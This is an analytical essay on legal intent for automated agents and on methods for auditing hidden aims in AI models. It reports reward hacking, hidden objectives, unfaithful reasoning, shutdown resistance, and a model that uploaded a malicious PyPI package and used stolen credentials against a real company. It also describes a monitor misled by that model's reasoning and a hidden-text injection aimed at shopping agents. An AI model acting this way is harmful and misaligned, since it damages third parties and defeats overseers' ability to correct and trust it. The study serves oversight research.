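Coscia's copper trades show how the scheme worked. The software offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed much larger buy orders at rising prices. These looked like demand, so the price rose and the five contracts sold. Then the software did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at a lower price while offering to sell 184. Once it had bought the five, it cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

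Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when a large order was partly filled or the small orders were completely filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

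Coscia argued in his defence that the orders were real and anyone could have traded on them. When regulators asked why the programs withdrew large orders but not small ones if they risked being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved his intent but that the evidence as a whole was enough.

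The rule about partly filled orders is especially revealing, because a trader who really wants 50 contracts is glad to get the first ten, but Coscia's software treated them as a reason to withdraw the order. Since this rule was part of the design, nobody had to rerun the programs to apply the counterfactual test of intent. The design helped to prove Coscia's intent, not Park's. Park had built the programs but took part in the trial as a witness.

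### When nobody specified the choice

Suppose B2C2 had used a language model with the instruction "keep quoting prices whatever happens", and the model had picked a price of 10 Bitcoin by itself when the orders ran out. The developers who trained the model had probably never thought about the price of Ether, and the employee who wrote the instruction might not have expected such a price either. Under the majority's test, neither was trying to exploit a mistake, so B2C2 would keep the money.

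It would apparently keep the money even if the model had written, "Anyone who pays this must be the victim of a malfunction, so ask for as much as possible." The majority wanted to catch this kind of exploitation, but no human would have had the thought. The judges quoted commentators who warned against making traders immune from the law of mistake because they use algorithms. Looking at the programmer's knowledge was meant to prevent that immunity, but it doesn't help much if the programmer didn't choose the price.

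The test could be stretched. If B2C2's own trials had shown the model exploiting pricing errors, the company would have known about the type of mistake involved. It might still argue that it had only ignored a risk and hadn't acted to take advantage of anybody. That would be harder to argue if B2C2 had already received one windfall and left the model running in the hope of another. The next victim could then rely on the majority's rule about knowledge acquired after the programming.

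The majority's definition of a deterministic program also doesn't fit a language model well. They equated always giving the same output for the same input with doing just what somebody programmed the software to do. A language model with its randomness turned off could do the first without doing the second. The better reason for looking at Boonen's state of mind was that he had chosen the number himself. The trial judge expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

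Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply to a model, because a reasonable trader would recognise the price as an error whoever or whatever had chosen it. But the test does not distinguish between a model naively following its instruction and one deliberately exploiting malfunctions, which is acceptable only for deciding who keeps the Bitcoin.

A criminal case would be harder still. Suppose Coscia had told an AI agent to make money in copper, and the agent had discovered by itself how to use decoys. The trading figures could be identical, but Park would have no request for a decoy to describe, and there might be no written rule for cancelling orders. Prosecutors would have to prove that Coscia had found out what the agent was doing and let it continue. Even then, he could argue that he knew the agent would cancel the orders but never intended it to. Combining what several employees knew,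 as in the Bank of New England case, might prove a trading company's knowledge but wouldn't prove its intent.

### Who is bound by an automated contract?

Contract law can often assign an automated action to someone without deciding what anyone intended. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Ordinary contract law still determines those terms.

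In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact, and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, which may depend on who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person needn't have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent attribution.

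The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will. Its drafters avoided the word "decision" in another article, in case it suggested that a system could make one. They considered adding a rule on how to establish what a user intended or knew, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment. Both kinds of evidence had mattered in the cases of Boonen and Coscia. But the drafters left the question to judges because existing legal requirements vary so much.

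Under Article 7, the refurbished drive is therefore the responsibility of the administrator's company, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The optional Article 8 makes an exception. The other side can't rely on an automated action if the responsible party couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the responsible party didn't expect it.

This probably wouldn't help the administrator, who could have expected a refurbished drive because the signed limits allowed one. The mandate also protects the merchant, who had no reason to think the customer would object. But suppose the merchant had hidden text in the product page telling agents to add a $10 warranty. The total would still be under $150, and every check might pass. Since the administrator couldn't reasonably have expected this and the merchant knew it, Article 8 should stop the merchant from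 relying on that part of the order.

How Article 8 would have applied to Quoine is less clear. Pulsar and Tomita could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. Under the guide, the test is what a reasonable person in the other side's situation ought to have known. The customers win, as Lord Mance wanted, if that person is looking at the trades, but the trades probably stand if that person has left a program running overnight, as B2C2 had. Article 8 also gives way to the parties' agreement, and under Quoine's terms filled orders were irreversible.

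Businesses can try to settle such questions beforehand with contract terms like those drafted in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). The European Law Institute had not approved these terms as of the May version.

The Model Law attributes a system's actions to its user, but the rule doesn't cover what the system detected. If a human employee of B2C2 had realised that the buyers were victims of a malfunction, a court would usually treat B2C2 as knowing it too. If a model had recorded the malfunction in its written reasoning, a court could similarly treat that record as a warning that B2C2 had received but not read. The court would only have to find that the warning was in the log, without finding that the model had a mind.

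## How well hidden aims can be found when the answer is known

An investigator who decides that the disk-cleaning agent was hiding its error can't look up whether that is right. Researchers therefore test investigative methods on models in which they have planted an aim or a hidden influence, so that they know what the investigator should find.

### Four ways to investigate an aim

Anthropic used four methods to examine why its models had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. An investigator could try all four on the deleted log.

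The simplest is to read the agent's chain of thought, though models don't always write down everything that influences them.

The investigator can also question the agent. They cut the transcript off just before the deletion, add a message such as "Why did you choose this log?" and let the model answer. They can do this many times with different wording. Anthropic found that a model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

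In resampling, the investigator edits the transcript and reruns the model from that point to see whether it acts differently. For the log, they could replace the entry about the customer table with a routine one, keep the file the same size, and compare how often the agent deletes it:

effect = P(deletes the log | original entry) − P(deletes the log | routine entry)

If the agent deletes the log in 90 of 100 runs with the original entry and 88 of 100 with the routine one, the original entry made little difference. If the second figure is 20, the original entry mattered a great deal, although the investigator would still have to show that the agent wanted to hide it. Anthropic has another model simulate the tools' responses to follow the agent for several steps, but these responses can be unrealistic. The agent may also misbehave in the reruns only because the earlier part of the transcript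 shows it misbehaving.

Finally, the investigator can study the agent's activations, which may contain signs of concealment that the agent never put into words. But people need tools to interpret the activations, and the tools make mistakes.

Reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions work only if the model describes its reasons accurately and honestly. Resampling and interpreting activations don't rely on the model's account, so a dishonest model could defeat them less easily. Even so, Anthropic currently trusts written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them and the other two methods are sensitive to small choices in how researchers apply them.

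### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The "verbaliser" receives the activation at one point in a text and writes a description of it. The "reconstructor" receives only the description and tries to recover the original activation.

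If h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

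The researchers hope that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. But a description can score well on the error measure without being true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. They now begin by training both models on ordinary summaries, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

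The tool has led to findings that people could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then looked for a cause and found faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

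The verbaliser also makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about details, and that claims it repeated at several neighbouring points were more likely to be true. They could measure this only for claims about the passage, which anyone can check against the text, and had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

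One of their cases shows how carefully investigators need to read these descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate technique supported this by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

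Editing a description gives stronger evidence than reading one. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This suggests the description had identified something that affected the model's choice.

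### A model that wanted to please its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had teams of people try to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model grades another model's answers during training, and its scoring can contain errors that the other model learns to exploit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on a large collection of text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.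 They did not train it to act on the other five, so if it acted on those too, that would suggest it was pursuing the general aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's planted objective without being told what it was. Success depends heavily on what investigators can access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at auditing this model relied crucially on its training data, where a search for "reward model" could turn up the invented paper. In a different contest, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

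An investigator who finds an aim by searching the training data is relying on the provenance of the aim rather than of the action. Few people outside the developer could do this. The administrator's company, for example, probably couldn't search the text its disk-cleaning agent learned from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit in 2026 with an AI agent as the investigator, giving it different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward models' errors, not just notice that the model added chocolate to a recipe. The agent could succeed without any training data when it had a natural language autoencoder and could converse with the model. It typically asked for something like a recipe, saw chocolate in the response, and found autoencoder descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

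Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into a fixed list of features, didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models. The natural language autoencoder helped the investigator connect the habits to the aim behind them, but it didn't help find more habits.

Investigators that could search all the data did worse than those limited to the first-stage text. They seemed to assume that the problem had come from the second stage, so they mostly searched there and missed the invented paper.

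The autoencoder named the objective without the training data, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had indirectly learned about the fictional paper. Any auditor with the model's weights could make such a copy. The autoencoder also named the objective only when the researchers used activations from near the middle of the network. At a later layer it mentioned particular habits but not the objective, and an investigator facing an unknown aim wouldn't know which layer to choose.

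### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing methods on a single planted aim can't establish which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models covering 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate examples of evasive answers, and also penalised some of them for confessing.

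An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched. The agent could always converse normally with the model, and most tools added a way around the model's training not to confess. For instance, the agent could write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text. In the "assisted" versions, another model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent.

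| What the investigating agent could use besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, assisted | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

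The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. Tools that do were useful mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only imitated evasive answers. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

The attempt to make models more honest failed because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its effort on these false confessions. If somebody adjusted the disk-cleaning agent's activations in the same way and it then admitted hiding its error, the admission would be weak evidence that it had hidden one.

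Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competition problems, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and coding.

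The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why aims from ordinary training may be different

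The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% is a reason to be cautious about real agents, because nobody knows which of the models with planted aims they resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that brief training on one behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. An aim that develops gradually over long, varied training might be more spread out.

Planted aims are also often described in the model's training data. Marks and colleagues' model was trained on text about reward-model bias before it learned to exploit that bias, so it already had a concept that an investigator could find. If the disk-cleaning agent had instead picked up its habit during training because graders gave higher marks to jobs with no visible errors, its training data might have contained nothing about agents that delete evidence. There might then be no single document or concept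 that explained its behavior. Models that learned from demonstrations, without a description, were harder to audit.

Success rates on planted aims also don't measure false accusations, because each of the 56 models had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An administrator would want to know how often the same investigator would accuse an agent that was hiding nothing.

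In some respects, an aim that arises by accident could be easier to find than one trained in deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing because models that readily confess would be poor stand-ins for ones that competently hide their aims. A model that acquired its aim by accident may not resist in this way, so a few direct questions might reveal the aim. But it would be unwise to count on this with an agent whose aim is to hide things.

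### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant an influence on a single answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

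In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models often failed this test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, frequently left out what had driven their answers. For some types of hint, faithfulness was as low as 25%.

Later results suggest that no single figure describes a model's faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. One would expect a different pattern from a model trying to cover up bad influences. The model may have mentioned the hints it judged objectionable and left out those it judged useful.

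*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that counting mentions can mislead, because a model might mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

*Thought Branches* (2025) uses resampling to study how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the model doesn't mention it. The hint might make the model accept an argument it would otherwise recognize as bad, or it might slightly bias many small judgements in one direction. It could also act at one stage, perhaps when the model first frames the question or when it finally weighs the evidence. Researchers can rerun the model from different sentences in its reasoning to see where the hinted answer becomes more likely.

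An investigator could do the same with the deleted log. Suppose the agent's reasoning listed five files, called three of them important and then chose to delete the log as the largest of the rest. If deleting the log became likely only after the agent had called a bigger file important, the investigator should ask why the agent called that file important. The agent might have had another reason for deleting the log, even if it was the largest file left.

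### A penalty on the wrong text

If a model's written reasoning reveals bad behaviour, a developer might be tempted to penalise the model for that reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

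Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 46 of them silent. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would see fewer admissions and might think the model was improving, although silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

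In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, because a penalty can make certain sentences rarer even if the model has no plan to deceive. The training run was also small and wasn't part of any model Google released. Dragan and Popa give the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

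Anthropic, like Google, has made this kind of error. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show how much the models' reasoning changed, but an investigator should know about it before treating a clean chain of thought as evidence of a good aim. Here too, judging evidence about intent requires a record of the model's provenance.

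### The sceptics and the chimpanzees

Some researchers doubt that tests like these have found aims at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI to have. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

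Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language looked successful for years. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. He may only have learned that signing a lot brought treats.

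Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes instead of measurements, uses experiments without control conditions, lacks a clear account of what would count as scheming, and describes results in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence doesn't support. In one often-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

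The lack of controls is probably the most damaging fault. In one study, models played chess against a strong program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a model that was just bad at chess would make such moves too.

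They also think a frightening scenario can hide how ordinary a result is. A model told both to solve as many problems as possible and to let itself be shut down may waver between the two instructions, and people call this resisting shutdown. If it were told to recommend one dessert but had also learned that another was better, it might waver in the same way without alarming anybody.

Tests with planted aims avoid some of this criticism because researchers already know the right answer and can compare tools on the same models. But they are more vulnerable to another of Summerfield and colleagues' arguments, which compares a model to an actor. Someone who convincingly plays a gangster needn't have a gangster's desires, and the performance doesn't predict what they will do offstage. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4, so their investigator was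 arguably discovering facts about a character.

Whether an agent is a saboteur or only playing one matters less to an administrator than it may seem, because an agent playing the role can still delete a real log. But the role might disappear when the situation changes, so the administrator couldn't use it to predict the agent's behaviour elsewhere. The complaint that all the evidence comes from artificial stories has also lost some force since models broke into real systems in 2026, although why they did so is still disputed.

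### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

Shutdown tests show how researchers can choose between explanations for a model's behaviour. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, had models solve maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some sabotaged the shutdown. They may have done so to keep running, to finish the problems, or because they couldn't tell which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

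Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* combined two of the four methods. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, which suggested that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. They then changed the prompt to say explicitly that complying with the shutdown took priority, and the model stopped resisting.

This result makes a strong survival drive very unlikely in that model and setting, since a model with one should have resisted a clear instruction too. Gemini may still have given some weight to staying on, either for its own sake or to finish the task, but less than it gave to an explicit order.

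Palisade Research also tried stricter wording, telling models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that this mostly reduced resistance, but that Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain that increase, but either a wish to survive or a strong drive to finish the task might.

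Further changes to the test could separate these explanations:

| Change to the test | If the model wants to survive | If it wants to finish the task | If it is unsure which instruction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that shutdown takes priority | May still resist | May still resist | Complies |
| Shut it down after the last problem | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Leave it running but switch off a tool it needs for the problems | Doesn't resist | Resists | May resist |

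The last two rows would be the most useful for Grok 4, because they give opposite predictions for a model aiming to survive and one aiming to finish the task. Shutting the model down after the last problem works like the counterfactual test of intent, because staying on then no longer helps with the task.

Even these tests could miss a cause that nobody had thought of. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) than when it was in the user's message. Neither a wish to survive nor a wish to finish the task would predict this difference, so some of the resistance probably depends on how models rank instructions from different places.

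## What investigators could and could not establish about Claude Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during security tests by Anthropic and again during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The transcripts showed each command it ran and much of its reasoning, in which it kept calling its targets simulated. Investigators in 2026 had to decide whether it believed this, and whether it would have acted differently if it hadn't. They had no known answer to check their findings against, because nobody had planted an aim in the model.

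### An exercise that reached the real internet

Anthropic had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target, in this case a fictional company, and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, which an outside firm had built, left the internet open. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking.

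Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reconstructs the run from a transcript of nearly 1,900 numbered actions:

| Actions | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it had found during the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python software |
| 85–560 | Looked for an email address and phone number to register with, and briefly for money |
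| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collected login details and used them on a real company |
| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on another malicious package until the session timed out |

The plan made some sense because a document in the exercise said that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain package, and nobody had registered that package's name on PyPI. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this as the solution. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably belonging to security vendors that inspect new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to open the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

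Investigators could therefore establish most of the provenance from the transcript, including which model acted, how it got online and what it did there. The transcript is less useful for determining what the model was authorized to do, because the prompt did not specify which systems were in scope.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July and described it as closer to an operational failure. The company said the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise described the model as "believing it was part of a simulation".

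In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In July, it had claimed both that Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated and that the model attacked them because of this belief. The first claim could be true without the second, so the evidence for each needs to be considered separately.

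### What did the model believe?

Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% (three cases) as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

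So Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, at least when somebody asked it to look for them. Some of the gap may still have been reasonable. The prompt had said there was no internet, and the exercise did contain simulated machines, while the copies had none of this context. Someone who starts out 99% sure of being in a simulation shouldn't abandon that view over one odd output:

odds of "real" afterwards = odds of "real" before × P(output | real) / P(output | simulated)

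If the odds of being on the real internet start at 1 to 99, one output that is ten times as likely there as in a simulation raises them only to 10 to 99. Three such outputs raise them to about 10 to 1 if they are independent, and Mythos 5 saw far more than three. The outputs weren't fully independent, because an elaborate simulation might fake them all, but the model still seems to have given them almost no weight. When security scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

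The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence accumulated that the internet was real. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model decided to upload the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might have real effects. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero around the time of publication. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the model's earlier work with a summary to save space.

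Other answers contradicted each other. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it then said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% at most. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

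Anthropic concludes that some of these answers can't have been honest reports of what the model believed. But it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. The model may instead have had no settled belief to report, which Smith and colleagues warned may sometimes be true of language models. Each answer would then have depended on how the researchers asked and what the model had just been doing.

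### Did the belief explain the attack?

If Mythos 5 attacked PyPI because it thought PyPI was simulated, then making it doubt this should have made it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by resampling from edited transcripts. Shortly before the decision to upload, the changes had these effects:

| Evidence the model saw | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details | Said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted against it about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
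| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never tried to upload the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |

The signs of realism changed what the model wrote but not what it did. In one rerun, it wrote that the index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". This is good evidence against the July explanation, since a model that considered its actions acceptable only because they were simulated should have hesitated once it doubted that they were.

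However, the signs may have changed the model's wording more than its conclusions. When Anthropic asked at the end of the reruns whether real people or systems might be affected, 17% of the answers acknowledged this, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the margins of error overlapped. The plain notice also shows that it mattered to the model whether the target was real. The model seems to have been willing to risk uploading the package to a target that was probably real, but not to one it knew was real.

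Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. When the reminder came immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of reruns. This fell to 55% when the model worked for one turn after the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the model's biased reading of new evidence.

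An agent might therefore stop following an administrator's initial instruction not to touch certain logs, even if the administrator has a perfect record of giving it. But the effect may be weaker in ordinary work, because these reruns began in the middle of a transcript full of misconduct.

### Other models, other mistakes

Two other incidents in the same assessment show that similar actions can depend on quite different beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the company's system.

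Evidence about authority changed Opus 4.7's behavior far more than evidence that the company was real. The model acted against the company in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record that the company had been in business for years. A banner saying that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked who had granted its supposed authority, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. A service that required a signed grant of authority would have raised this question before the attack.

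An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had stopped, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. The original transcript alone could therefore suggest, wrongly, that the model reliably avoided harming real companies.

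The reruns also suggest that Mythos 5 had kept going because it had no approved way to give up after the exercise shut down its original target. When Anthropic offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time, within four turns of losing the target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command, but the command didn't work. That model tried to quit eight times, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's machine.

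### Weak evidence from activations

Researchers also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't put into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly called the environment simulated, a natural language autoencoder described its activations as indicating something real. Another tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

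Both results suggest that the model was less certain than it sounded, but neither shows that it secretly knew the truth. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Descriptions that seem more incriminating, of the model "building a justification for continuing", appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). In those answers the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the descriptions may just reflect the text. Anthropic treats the evidence from activations as inconclusive by itself.

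### Biased and reckless, but in what sense?

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness. It uses "biased reasoning" to mean interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions, and "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. The legal meaning of recklessness is somewhat different because it requires consciously disregarding a substantial risk.

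Mythos 5 came closest to recklessness in the legal sense around the time it decided to upload the package. It remarked in its reasoning that bot protection on the registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others install) and wouldn't be okay. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and went ahead. A person who did this would have noticed the risk and disregarded it.

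By the time it published the package, the model almost always denied the risk. That looks more like negligence, unless a court took its earlier awareness into account. The answers to researchers are also imperfect evidence of awareness, because researchers got them by interrupting and questioning copies of the model, and the question may have raised a possibility that the original wasn't considering.

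Wilful blindness fits less well because it requires believing that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic considers negligent, but failing to check isn't deliberate avoidance. It also once put the probability that the internet was real at 5%, which is far below what the doctrine requires. A 5% chance of attacking strangers could still be a substantial risk.

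### A monitor that accepted the excuse

The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's offline monitors, an AI that reviews transcripts after the event. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the PyPI run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results.

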